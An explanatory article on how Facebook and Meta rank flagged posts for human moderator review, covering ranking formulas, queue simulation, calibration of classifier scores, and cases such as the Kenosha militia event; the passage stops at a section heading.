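# How Social Media Platforms Decide Which Posts Human Moderators Review First

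## Why platforms need a review queue, and what it has to decide

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. On the largest social media platforms, software does most of this work, and people decide some of the cases that the software cannot settle. Flagged posts that still need a human moderator's decision wait in a review queue. More posts enter the queue than moderators can read, so the platform has to rank them, and moderators may never see the posts near the bottom.

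Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published an unusual amount about its review queue. People post billions of pieces of content a day on its platforms, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (last updated in 2023). *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports over 2 million reviews a day and around 15,000 reviewers in December 2021. If every reviewer worked every day, each would make about 133 decisions a day. If they worked five days a week, about 10,700 would work on a given day, and each would make about 187 decisions, or one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift without breaks. In 2018 the company, then named Facebook, already reported about 15,000 reviewers and said that they focused on accuracy, not quotas (Facebook, 2018).

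These reviews cover a small share of posts, but the exact share is harder to determine. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a Facebook figure of 60 billion posts a month for spring 2023, or about 2 billion a day. Dividing the 2021 review count by that figure suggests that people reviewed roughly one post in a thousand. This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the two figures come from different years and two reviews can concern the same post.

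Reviewers also differ in the languages they read and the skills they have. Meta's *People behind our review teams* (2022) describes staff of partner companies at more than 20 sites, working in over 50 languages, and a post in Tagalog has to go to somebody who reads Tagalog. Each language and skill therefore has its own review capacity, and one queue can be overloaded while another is nearly empty.

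These figures are now out of date. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that large language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests.

### From upload to decision

A post comes to the platform's attention when a user reports it or a classifier flags it. A classifier is a program that scores content by how likely it is to break a particular rule. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook engineers about simulating the queue, calls the review task created by a report or flag a job. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs, and a report against a whole page can create separate jobs for the posts on it.

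Only some flagged posts reach a human reviewer. Software may immediately remove a post that it rates as almost certain to break the rules, and it ranks less certain cases for human review. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explained this process when Facebook announced that ranking had replaced order of arrival. Software then routes each post to a reviewer by subject and language. The reviewer can leave the post up, take it down or pass it to a colleague, and the decision is added to the classifiers' training data. Meta says its technology may also handle user reports without a reviewer, by analysing the reported content and either acting on it or taking no action.

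Lykouris and Weng describe the usual rule for sorting posts as a pair of thresholds on a score for expected harm. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, with the lower threshold at 0.30 and the upper at 0.95 (both numbers are invented). The platform removes a post at 0.97 without human review, sends a post at 0.60 to reviewers, and leaves a post at 0.10 up unreviewed. Reviewers get the middle band because that is where their decisions are most likely to differ from the software's. The weakness, which Lykouris and Weng stress, is that fixed thresholds don't adjust to how many posts arrive or how many reviewers are working. On a bad day the middle band can hold far more posts than reviewers can reach, and the posts they don't reach stay up, just as they would with a score of 0.10.

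### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

Lykouris and Weng separate three decisions that people often attribute to "the algorithm". Classification determines whether a post stays up or comes down if no human decides. Admission determines whether it enters the review queue, and scheduling determines which waiting post the next free reviewer gets. A fault in one can look like a fault in another, and several Oversight Board cases show the difference.

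The Oversight Board, an independent body of outside experts that Meta set up, has heard users' appeals against the company's decisions on posts since October 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing posts from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), Meta missed fewer violations but also removed many posts that its rules allowed. One was a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. Meta removed it and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review at either point. The video never entered a review queue, so a better-ordered queue would not have helped it.

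In an earlier case, a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian Instagram picture showing symptoms of breast cancer, although the rules allow nudity for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta later improved how its software reads such text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change contributed to sending 2,500 more pieces of content to human review that the software would previously have removed. Better classification therefore gave reviewers more work, which matters for any proposal to remove less content automatically.

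Scheduling can go wrong even when the other two choices were right. Makhijani and colleagues point out that a queue can starve, meaning its jobs are properly admitted but never reviewed, if the people who can work on it can also work on a higher-priority one.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A weight for how much harm a given type of violation does | A death threat weighs more than a nude photograph |
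| Predicted virality | A forecast of how many more views a post will receive, or how fast | 50,000 more views by midnight |
| Likelihood of violation | A classifier's estimate of the chance that a post breaks the rules | 0.6 for hate speech |
| Calibration | Adjusting scores so that they match observed outcomes and allow comparison across classifiers | Reviewers find violations in only 40% of posts scored 0.8, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 |
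| Turnaround time | The time between a job entering the queue and its decision | In at 9:00, decided at 9:45: 45 minutes |
| Prevalence | The share of all content views that fall on violating posts, estimated from a random sample | 20 violating views in 10,000: 0.2% |
| Missed violation | A rule-breaking post that stays up (a false negative) | A coded Polish post urging transgender people to suicide, which Meta left up |
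| Wrongful removal | A permitted post that the platform takes down (a false positive) | The breast cancer picture |

Severity is the least objective of these. Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, wrote in *Hard Questions* that the company could not compare terrorist propaganda with images of child abuse numerically. It could only sort them into categories and set priorities, which involved some subjectivity. Four years later, Avadhanula and colleagues described a severity function that gives every type of violation a number. A ranking score needs such a number, but assigning one doesn't make the underlying judgment less subjective.

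The term "predicted virality" has a smaller ambiguity. Meta's public explanation refers to how quickly people are sharing a post, whereas its engineers forecast future views. These measures can differ. A post that spread quickly yesterday but has since stalled has already reached many people, and removing it would prevent few further views.

Calibration matters because the scores come from very different tools. Some of Meta's risk models were trained on years of reviewers' decisions, and others are hand-written rules that match a phrase. Avadhanula and colleagues note that the raw outputs may not be directly comparable, so sorting the queue by them would favour posts scored by whichever model produces higher numbers.

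Platforms measure prevalence to catch what the review queue misses. Companies often quote the share of removed posts that their software found before any user reported them. Facebook (2021) put this share at over 97% for hate speech, but conceded in the same statement that it does not show what the company is missing, because it leaves out posts that nobody flagged. User reports have a related gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) starts from the premise that a safety team needs to know what users saw as well as what they reported. The paper therefore uses a random sample of views. This also avoids the problem of selective labels, where a platform normally learns the truth only about the posts it chose to review.

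The measure assumes that harm is proportional to views, as Meta's *Prevalence* acknowledges. A threat that only its target reads therefore adds almost nothing to the measure.

### Why order of arrival does badly

In a hypothetical queue, three jobs are waiting, and the one reviewer who reads their language has time to decide only one before her shift ends.

| Post | Entered the queue | Likelihood of violation | Views still to come |
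|---|---|---|---|
| A, a rude reply | 9:00 | 0.5 | 40 |
| B, a nude photograph | 9:10 | 0.9 | 3,000 |
| C, a video threatening a named person | 9:20 | 0.6 | 50,000 |

If she reviews posts in order of arrival, she opens A first and can expect to prevent 20 views of violating content (0.5 × 40). Opening B would prevent 2,700, and opening C 30,000. Severity widens the gap further, which is why Meta's ranking score multiplies predicted views by severity. Ranking alone doesn't solve the problem, because a queue sorted only by likelihood of violation would have sent her to B instead of C.

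If she had time for all three, the order would matter much less. Delays grow abruptly when the work comes close to filling the available hours. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the work by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, against 1,660 hours of reviewers' time. Average turnaround time rose sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. When posts are reviewed in order of arrival, threats are delayed along with everything else, but a ranked queue can shift most of that delay onto posts like A.

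Someone may have reported A, and reviewing reports in order of arrival would at least have given that person a turn. Schultz compared Facebook's practice to triage in an emergency room, where every patient matters but the most critical go first. The comparison is a little generous, because a hospital eventually treats a sprained ankle, while a queue that always holds more work than reviewers have time for may never reach some reports. King and Gotimer said openly that reviewers would become less likely to look at low-severity reports on posts that few people see.

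### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies. Their statements are good evidence of what a policy was on a given date, but weaker evidence that it worked. Meta submitted its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 to an outside auditor, who concluded in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) that they were fairly stated in all material respects. But the auditor used criteria that Meta had specified, so the audit doesn't show whether Meta counted the right things.

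The figures also depend on who does the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence largely to better reviewer training, which changed how people labelled the samples, so users may not have seen any more of this content than before. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that around 91% of removals on Facebook were correct, which means roughly one in eleven was a mistake, but Meta labels the sample behind that estimate too. Comparisons over time will soon get even harder, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help to measure prevalence from the next reports on.

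Engineering papers are the best source on how these systems work. They include formulas and test designs that press releases don't, and they report difficulties. However, their authors mostly work for the company whose system they describe, and Makhijani and colleagues disguised the scales on their charts to protect sensitive information. The company may also have replaced the system since the paper was written.

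Oversight Board decisions have the opposite strengths. The Board can ask Meta about a particular post, and the answers sometimes reveal what the software did at each step, as with the hospital video. But the decisions can't show how common a problem is, because a committee picks the few cases the Board hears for their significance. Users had sent the Board more than a million appeals by the end of 2021, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report*.

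Court filings can reveal internal documents that a company would never have published, but the party that files them chooses the passages, and its allegations are unproven until a court rules on them. Regulators can legally compel companies to answer questions, so their findings are stronger evidence than a voluntary statement. A transparency report required by law is still the company's account of itself. Press interviews with staff are often the earliest sign that practice has drifted from policy, and the hardest to check. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (November 2026) relayed what Meta employees had told the Guardian about "skeleton teams" with as little as half their former staff. Meta replied that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do, a figure from its own tests.

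## Facebook's 2020 change from order of arrival to a ranked queue

Until 2020, Facebook's reviewers took flagged posts "more or less chronologically", according to The Business Standard's *Facebook using artificial intelligence to sort content for quicker moderation*, which relayed a report by The Verge. There were exceptions. Schultz had compared the company's practice to triage in 2018, and in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) Guy Rosen, then its vice president of integrity, said the company had always wanted to reach live video very fast. The order of less urgent posts depended mainly on when they were reported.

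Most of those jobs came from users. Under the earlier system, according to VentureBeat, software removed low-priority content by itself, and reviewers got the high-priority content that users had reported. Meta later gave two reasons for abandoning this system. Reviewers spent too much time on posts that did little harm or clearly broke no rule, and many of their decisions added little to the classifiers' training. A classifier trained on thousands of harmless insults gains almost nothing from one more, but it may gain a lot from a slur that its training data lacks.

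Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, which Rosen said also sped up a reorganisation the company had already begun. Reviewers could not look at the most graphic material at home with family around them. From April to June the company therefore acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury than in the previous quarter, and on Instagram it also acted on fewer posts involving child nudity and sexual exploitation.

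It is very hard to tell what ranking achieved because it coincided with a smaller workforce, more automatic removal and restricted appeals. Facebook did not calculate the prevalence of graphic violence or adult nudity for the second quarter, and it had not yet published any prevalence figure for hate speech. Hate speech removals on Facebook rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, but Rosen credited automated detection for the increase.

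### What Facebook disclosed and what it withheld

In August 2020 King and Gotimer named virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation as factors in the new ranking. They also announced that Facebook would handle every type of violation the way it had handled spam for years, with software acting first and people reviewing what was left. Reviewers would spend more of their time on appeals and checking the software's work.

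Facebook gave more detail at a press briefing in November. VentureBeat reported that user reports and classifier flags now went into a single collection, which software filtered, ranked and cleared of duplicates before reviewers saw it. As a result, a post nobody had reported could rank above one that a user had complained about. Removing duplicates saves a lot of work, since forty reports of the same photograph rarely need forty reviews. But the number of reports is also information, and the system loses it unless it records the count before discarding the copies.

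It isn't clear when the ranking began. Rosen described it in the present tense on 11 August, while The Business Standard's account of the November briefing described it as still to come. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook's A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*, wrote only that Facebook had begun in 2020 to use AI to set the order of review. Facebook may have introduced the ranking gradually, by language or type of violation, but its public statements give no such schedule.

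The company also did not disclose how much weight it gave to severity, virality and likelihood of a violation. Without the weights, outsiders can tell little about which posts come first. In a hypothetical case, a post threatening suicide will get another 200 views and a spam link another 2 million, and the classifiers are equally confident that each breaks the rules. If the ranking score multiplies views by severity, the suicide threat comes first only if its severity weight is more than 10,000 times that of spam. If the software instead sorts by severity and uses views only to break ties, the threat comes first as long as it is rated more severe than spam.

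Facebook's staff described aims that could lead to either design. Ryan Barnes, a product manager, told reporters that the company was "prioritising real-world imminent harm above all", as Gadgets 360 quoted her. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Kahn that the aim was to limit prevalence, which depends on views. On the August call, a CNET reporter had asked Rosen how the system would compare a suicide threat in a live video with the same threat in an ordinary post. Rosen answered that the written threat would also rank very high, but gave no rule for comparing the two. Facebook has a fair reason to keep exact weights from spammers, who could use them to stay just below the threshold, but that reason is much weaker for the broad order of priorities.

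Barnes also said that "all content violations" would still receive some substantial human review. This is hard to reconcile with the August statement that reviewers would become less likely to look at low-severity reports on posts few people see. Perhaps Barnes meant that people would review some posts in every category of violation, which could still leave some reports unread. Many reports did go unread, and Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that Facebook was still telling some users three years later that nobody had read their reports.

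### Two failures in the summer of 2020

On Monday 27 July 2020, the news site Breitbart shared a video from the group America's Frontline Doctors. The speakers claimed that the drug hydroxychloroquine cured COVID-19 and that masks were unnecessary, according to SoyaCincau (2020). Facebook removed the video at about 9:30 that evening, after more than 14 million people had watched it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). At a congressional hearing two days later, Representative David Cicilline said it had received roughly 20 million views in five hours, according to The Hill's *Cicilline grills Zuckerberg on coronavirus misinformation*. A BuzzFeed article quoted by Media Matters reported 14 million views in six hours, and said that other accounts kept sharing the video after it was gone from Breitbart's page.

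On the lower count, the video gained an average of 2.3 million views an hour, so removing it one hour sooner would have prevented many views. Facebook admitted taking several hours to act and promised to review why this "took longer than it should have". It doesn't appear to have published the findings. The video may have sat in a review queue, or reviewers may have passed it quickly to policy staff who then took hours to decide. Better ordering would have shortened only the first kind of delay. The new ranking may also have been running already, since Rosen described it as current practice two weeks later.

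The second failure came a month later in Kenosha, Wisconsin, during protests over the police shooting of Jacob Blake. On the morning of 25 August, a self-described militia called the Kenosha Guard posted a call to "take up arms" and created a Facebook event for that evening. BuzzFeed News obtained comments from the event page, including one from someone who planned "to kill looters and rioters tonight". Late that night, a 17-year-old with a rifle shot three people, killing two. Facebook said he had not followed the militia's page or signed up for the event, so the page's role in the shooting is unproven.

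Users had reported the event at least 455 times. According to an internal Facebook report seen by BuzzFeed News, these made up 66% of all event reports that day, which implies a total of about 690, and the next most reported event had 18. All four moderators who reviewed the event cleared it, as did several automated reviews. One woman reported it at 10:38 p.m., about an hour before the shooting. Facebook notified her the next morning, at about the time she learned of the deaths, that the group had broken no rules.

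Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called this "an operational mistake". He told staff that the reports had gone to contractors who did not know how certain militias operate, and that the team that handles dangerous organisations recognised the violation on a second review. Part of his account was wrong, because the militia itself had deleted the event and Facebook had removed only the militia's page. Facebook later apologised to BuzzFeed News for the error.

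Further reporting pointed to the reviewers' instructions. According to BuzzFeed News, contract moderators could remove an event that asked people to bring guns to a place of worship, but they could not act on other calls to bring guns unless these explicitly intimidated a protected group. Farhana Khera, who led the civil rights organisation Muslim Advocates, said after a call with Facebook that the moderators did not know they were supposed to pass such complaints to specialists. Zuckerberg later disputed that the call-to-arms rule covered the Kenosha post, and the company had removed the page under a separate rule against militias, Gadgets 360 reported. Whichever rule applied, the moderators had opened the event and judged it wrongly.

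Better ordering could therefore have helped with the doctors' video, if the video was waiting for a reviewer, but hardly with the Kenosha event. If the event had moved to the top of the same queue, reviewers would have made the same wrong decision sooner; it needed to reach different people. The employee who wrote the internal report proposed that Facebook monitor spikes in reports about events and investigate them immediately. The Kenosha event had 25 times as many reports as the next most reported event, so even a crude alarm would have detected it. None of the three announced ranking factors is a count of reports.

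A ranking that gave heavy weight to views might even have moved the event down the queue. The militia's page had about 3,000 likes, which is small compared with an audience of 14 million, and only a high severity weight could have offset that. According to VentureBeat, when The Wall Street Journal found that Facebook had mishandled users' reports, the company conceded that much of the content would have received low priority because it was unlikely to go viral.

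### How a job reaches a reviewer

According to the paper on QUEST, Facebook's queue simulator, the company divides review jobs among multiple queues, although its announcements gave the impression of a single list with the worst post at the top. Each job has a content type, a language, a market (the region where the post originated) and a suspected violation. Jobs with similar attributes share a queue, and the company groups queues into segments by features such as severity. Reviewers' skills determine which queues they may work on.

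Suppose a user in Brazil reports a video as hate speech. The report creates a job, which joins a queue of similar Portuguese-language jobs within a segment. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a segment, then a queue in it that matches the reviewer's skills, and finally the highest-ranked job in that queue. If a video needs checking at intervals, the system pauses its job and reopens it later. It moves a job to another queue if no available reviewer has the skills for it.

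The ranking score decides the order only within a queue. A high-scoring post can wait behind a low-scoring one if the system serves the low-scoring post's queue first. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* outlines the same sequence, in which automation routes content by subject and language before software ranks it.

Makhijani and colleagues built a simulator, QUEST, because Facebook could not easily try out changes on the real queues. New staff take a long time to hire and train, and in a controlled experiment the test and comparison groups would affect each other, because the same reviewer may serve queues in both. QUEST replays past jobs using the times reviewers logged in, their skills and the views each post gained while it waited. The engineers can then change one thing, such as the number of reviewers, and rerun the same days.

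Standard queueing theory was not enough either. Its best-known rule for setting priorities, the c-mu rule, ranks jobs by waiting cost multiplied by speed of service, highest first. The proof that this is optimal assumes a steady flow of work, enough staff to handle it and a known cost of delay. Makhijani and colleagues write that neither of the first two conditions holds at Facebook. The cost of delay is also unknown because it depends partly on the post's severity, which any ranking has to guess before a reviewer has looked at the post.

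The paper also discloses a factor missing from the public lists, the time a review takes. Its measure, called review value, weighs the bad experiences a review prevents against the cost and effort of doing it. Review value is similar to integrity value but accounts for reviewers' time. A single review can take from a few seconds to many minutes. If a photograph takes ten seconds to review and a video takes five minutes, reviewing the video has to prevent thirty times as much harm to be worth as much per minute. This is a sensible way to use scarce time, though it puts a long video with one dangerous passage at a disadvantage.

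The paper's charts use simulated data and disguised scales, so they can show that one rule performs better than another under given conditions, but not by how much.

### Raising a job's rank as it waits

For reports that need a very fast answer, Makhijani and colleagues considered this ranking formula:

p(t) = p_escalate + α · commit(t)

The first term is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the job will need to be escalated, or passed up for special handling. In the second term, commit(t) grows with the time t that the job has spent in the queue, and α sets how much waiting counts. Facebook wanted likely escalations handled quickly, but it also had to review every job in these queues within a fixed time limit, called a service level agreement.

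The paper does not give the exact form of commit(t), so this example uses the number of hours waited. Job Y enters at 8:00 with an escalation probability of 0.1, and riskier jobs with a probability of 0.7 keep arriving after it. With α at 0.05, Y needs a head start of 12 hours to make up the difference of 0.6, so riskier jobs go ahead of it only if they arrive before 20:00. With α at 0.3, the cut-off is 10:00. If α were zero, every riskier job would go ahead of Y, however late it arrived, while a very large α would bring back order of arrival.

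As expected, when α rose in the simulations, reviewers missed the time limit less often but escalated jobs waited longer. A simulator can't find the correct value of α on its own, because managers have to decide how many extra minutes a likely emergency can wait in exchange for fewer missed time limits.

A waiting-time term limits how many later jobs can overtake an earlier one. In the example with α at 0.05, even a new job certain to lead to an escalation can't overtake Y after 18 hours, because no probability exceeds 1. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will review Y by a given time. If jobs arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, the backlog grows under any formula, and the waiting-time term makes urgent jobs wait longer too.

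The waiting-time term also fits poorly with the aim of preventing views, because it raises a post's rank even when few views are still to come. The better argument for the term is that someone reported the post and the platform promised an answer within a set time.

The Kenosha case suggests another problem with the first term. If the classifier learns from past escalations, and moderators have no instruction to escalate calls to arms, it will give such events a low probability of escalation. The lack of instruction that led moderators to clear these events would then also lead the formula to rank them lower in the queue.

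### Ranking by predicted views and topic

Makhijani and colleagues tested a different formula for posts that spread quickly:

s = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are classifiers' estimates of the probability that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID-19, respectively. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly the platform favours each topic. The multiplier is the largest ("max") of the four numbers in the brackets, so a post on none of the three topics has a multiplier of 1 and ranks by predicted views alone. With all three weights set to 4, some invented posts would score as follows.

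| Post | Predicted views | Highest topic probability | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about a vaccine | 10,000 | 0.9 (health) | 3.6 | 36,000 |
| A football clip | 30,000 | 0.05 (civic) | 1 | 30,000 |
| A joke that mentions a mayor | 20,000 | 0.2 (civic) | 1 | 20,000 |

The vaccine post moves ahead of a clip with three times its audience. The joke gets no boost, because with a weight of 4, a topic probability must exceed 0.25 to have any effect.

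This formula doesn't account for severity or likelihood of violation, so accurate vaccine advice gets the same boost as a false cure. The engineers were aiming for coverage, the share of widely seen posts that a person has reviewed, and for that purpose it makes sense to look at a popular health post before anyone suspects it. As a result, reviewers also spend time on popular posts that break no rule.

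Raising the weights increased coverage of the three topics and reduced coverage of widely seen posts overall. A fairly low weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage, with a modest loss in overall coverage. With that weight and a COVID-19 probability near 1, the doctors' video would have ranked as if it had almost four times its predicted audience, provided that the model forecasting views had detected the surge early enough.

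### How a low-ranked queue starves

None of these formulas creates more reviewing time. The simulated transfer of a queue to Texas made average turnaround time seven times as long, although utilisation (the share of reviewers' available time spent handling jobs) rose only from 96.4% to 99.6%. Idle time fell from 59 hours to 7. In the simplest textbook queue, average turnaround time is inversely proportional to the share of time that staff are idle, so cutting idle time to about an eighth should make turnaround about eight times as long, which is close to the simulator's sevenfold increase. A manager who cut the 59 idle hours as waste would therefore make the queue longer.

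When reviewers have little or no spare capacity, the order in which the system serves segments and queues determines which jobs wait. Facebook's engineers considered two methods. Under strict ranking, which they call stack ranking, a free reviewer always takes a job from the highest-ranked segment that has one she can do. Under percentage allocation, the system picks a segment at random, with a fixed probability for each.

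Strictly ranking queues can leave the lower-ranked ones unreviewed. For example, ten reviewers who can each decide 100 jobs a day, and who all have the skills for two queues, can make 1,000 decisions a day between them. If the upper queue receives 950 jobs a day, the lower one gets the remaining 50 decisions. If the upper queue receives 1,000 or more, the lower one gets none, and its most dangerous post waits behind the mildest post in the upper queue. A better ranking score within the lower queue would not help in that case, because no reviewer reaches any of its posts.

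If two of the ten moderators could work only on the lower queue, that queue would get 200 decisions a day however busy the upper one was. Under strict ranking, training everybody for everything removes this protection, although it normally makes a workforce more flexible. A platform can restore some of the protection by capping the capacity each segment may use or by reserving a percentage for the lower queue.

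Makhijani and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated market with 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C. Most jobs with a high review value were in A and C. The first method ranked the segments strictly, A before B before C. The second gave each free reviewer a 60% chance of a job from A or C, with A first, and a 40% chance of a job from B.

Adding reviewers shortened the turnaround time for segment A under both strategies, but much more under strict ranking. When capacity was low, strict ranking also produced more total review value, because nearly all the available time went to A. As capacity grew, the split began to produce more value, because reviewers started to reach the valuable jobs in C, which under strict ranking they left until they had finished B.

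The result is weaker evidence for reserving some capacity for lower segments than it first appears, because the strict strategy placed B, which held few valuable jobs, ahead of C, which held many. Some of the split's advantage may come from C no longer waiting behind B. Testing a strict order of A, C and then B would have separated this effect from that of reserving capacity, but the engineers do not report doing so. That order would also have made B the segment most likely to go unreviewed, and the people who report posts in B would have no way of knowing.

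## Meta's score for ranking posts: predicted views times severity

Facebook's engineers tried several formulas for ordering the posts within a queue. In a paper for a 2022 workshop on running machine learning systems in practice, Avadhanula and colleagues describe the one that Meta deployed for all types of violation together. Their paper is still the fullest public account of how a large platform scores posts for human review.

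### Fixed quotas, then a single model

At first, Meta gave each type of violation its own risk score and a fixed share of reviewers' time. Suppose the reviewers for one language can make 1,000 decisions a day, with 500 reserved for nudity and 500 for hate speech. If a football match prompts 2,000 hateful posts, 1,500 of them go unread that day, while the nudity reviewers may be working through harmless beach photographs. Quotas ensure that every type of violation gets some review, but someone has to guess the right split in advance. The guess soon goes out of date because people who want to break the rules keep changing what they post.

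The classifiers were just as fragmented. According to Facebook's *Community Standards report*, one classifier checked a photo for nudity, another for violence, and others analyzed the text and the comments. Meta points out that a picture and its caption can each be harmless alone but offensive together, which classifiers that process only one part will miss. In 2019 the company described a replacement, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which turns all the parts of a post into one numerical representation used for every type of violation.

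WPIE made a single ranking possible. It probably supplied the scores for the ranked queue that Facebook announced in 2020, since it was still in use in August 2021. Avadhanula and colleagues report that it worked much better than fixed quotas but was less precise on a given type of violation than a model built for that type. They also report that it was slow to pick up new trends, because Meta retrained it only periodically and it sent too few unfamiliar posts to reviewers.

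The company therefore went back to using many specialised models, and built a ranker that combines their scores.

### What the constant does

The ranker's aim is to maximise integrity value, Meta's measure of the benefit of removing a violating post:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

A post that breaks no rule has a severity of zero. For posts that still await review, the ranker uses expected severity, which is the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity. A post with a 60% chance of being a threat of severity 100 has an expected severity of 60. The formula gives the same expected severity, 2, to a certain violation of severity 2 and to a post with a 2% chance of being a violation of severity 100.

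These invented posts show what the constant does:

| Post | Expected severity | Predicted views | Score with constant 0 | Score with constant 1,000 | Score with constant 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 | 104,000 |
| B | 60 | 200 | 12,000 | 72,000 | 132,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 900,000 | 90,000 | 90,100 | 90,200 |

With a constant of 1,000, the posts rank in the order A, C, B, and with 2,000 they rank B, A, C. Post B overtakes C when the constant passes about 1,300 and overtakes A at about 1,520, so a fairly small change moves it from last place to first. The scores of A and C hardly change, because their predicted views are far larger than the constant.

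The constant adds the same number of views to every post's prediction. With a constant of 2,000, a threat that only its target will read counts as if another 2,000 people were going to see it. Among posts with few predicted views, the order then depends almost entirely on severity. Without the constant, the suicide threat with 200 predicted views would have to be more than 10,000 times as severe as the spam link with 2 million to rank first. A constant of 2,000 lowers that ratio to 910.

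Meta tuned the constant to give enough priority to severe posts that are not spreading. It hasn't published the constant's value or the severity numbers, so outsiders can't tell how it weighs harm to one victim against a large audience.

### From many scores to one estimate of severity

Every risk model scores every post. A 0.8 from a trained classifier may indicate less risk than a 0.5 from a hand-written rule, so the ranker first has to put the scores on a common scale.

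For each model, it divides the range of scores into bins, whose boundaries depend on how that model's past scores were distributed. Within a bin it multiplies the score by a coefficient β, which it estimates from posts that people have already reviewed:

β = sum of (score × severity found) ÷ sum of (score²)

Suppose a hate speech classifier gave ten posts a score of 0.8, and reviewers found that four were violations of severity 10 and six were not violations. The numerator is 0.8 × 40 = 32 and the denominator is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, so β is 5. A new post with a score of 0.8 has an estimated severity of 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is the average that reviewers found. Now suppose a hand-written rule gives 0.5 to any post it matches, and nine of its last ten matches were violations of severity 10. Its β is 18, so its score of 0.5 becomes an estimated severity of 9. The rule's posts rank above the classifier's,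 although their raw scores were lower.

The ranker uses the highest of a post's rescaled scores as its estimated severity. Engineers can then see which model put a post at the top of the queue, which helps them find the fault when one type of violation suddenly fills the queue. But taking the maximum discards information, since a post that three models rate at 5 ranks no higher than a post that only one model rates at 5. The highest of many uncertain estimates also tends to be too high, which favours posts in areas where Meta has built many models.

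### Sending uncertain posts to review

Meta learns how severe a post is only if somebody reviews it. If the ranker always chose the post with the highest estimate, a few unrepresentative early reviews could cause a permanent error. A good new model whose first few flags happened to be harmless would get a low coefficient, its later flags would rank low in the queue, and reviewers would never see the posts that could correct the mistake.

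Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a player learns what a machine pays only by spending a coin on it. Meta's answer is a standard one called an upper confidence bound. The ranker adds a margin u to each coefficient, and the margin is large when few reviewed posts support the estimate:

u = σ × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ sum of (score²))

Here σ measures how widely the severities that reviewers found scatter around the estimate, and δ is the accepted chance that the true coefficient exceeds β + u. The sum covers the reviewed posts in the bin.

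For example, suppose σ is 5, δ is 0.05, and every score is 0.8. An established model has a β of 5 based on 10,000 reviewed posts, so its margin is 0.11 and its posts have an estimated severity of 4.09. A new model has a β of 3 based on 25 reviewed posts. Its margin is 2.16, which raises its posts' estimated severity from 2.4 to 4.13, just above the established model's. If reviewers check another 75 of its posts and β stays at 3, the margin halves and the estimate drops to 3.27. Meta has then used some reviewing time on less severe posts, but it has a more precise estimate of the severity of posts the new model flags.

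The margin reflects doubt about a model's accuracy, so even a post with a 50% chance of breaking the rules gets almost no boost if reviewers have already seen thousands like it.

A more serious limit is that the margin is multiplied by the model's score, so a post that every model scores at zero stays at zero however large the margins are. The ranker can explore which models to trust, but it cannot discover posts that all of them miss. Avadhanula and colleagues also do not list user reports among its inputs. Unless Meta adds them at another stage, a reported post written in a code that no model recognises would end up near the bottom of the queue. Sending reviewers a small random sample of posts would cover this gap. Meta already draws random samples to measure prevalence, but the engineers do not mention using them for this purpose.

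### Keeping the estimates current

The ranker updates its coefficients every five minutes using only the two running sums, so it doesn't have to go back through all past reviews. In the hate speech example, these sums were 32 and 6.4. If a reviewer finds that another post with a score of 0.8 is a violation of severity 10, the sums become 40 and 7.04, β rises from 5 to 5.68, and the estimate for posts with that score rises from 4 to 4.5. Avadhanula and colleagues write that this method replaced tens of thousands of database queries with a single look-up.

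Older decisions count for less. The ranker multiplies each one by γ^τ, where τ is the post's age in hours and γ is slightly below 1, and drops it after a fixed time. Meta hasn't disclosed γ, but at 0.99 a decision would keep 79% of its weight after a day and 18% after a week. Discounting should also restart exploration. When reviewers stop seeing a model's posts, the sums behind its coefficient shrink, the margin grows, and eventually some of those posts rank high enough to be reviewed again.

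The engineers describe the racist abuse of black English footballers after the European Championship final of July 2021. Much of it consisted of emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly wrote a model that flagged posts combining these emojis with talk of football, and used each post's estimated tone to judge how likely it was to be abusive. The ranker could learn from the first reviews how reliable this model was, and could lower its weight once the abuse died down. Avadhanula and colleagues report "substantial improvements" in how fast Meta removed new variants of violating content, but give no figures.

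### How Meta forecasts views

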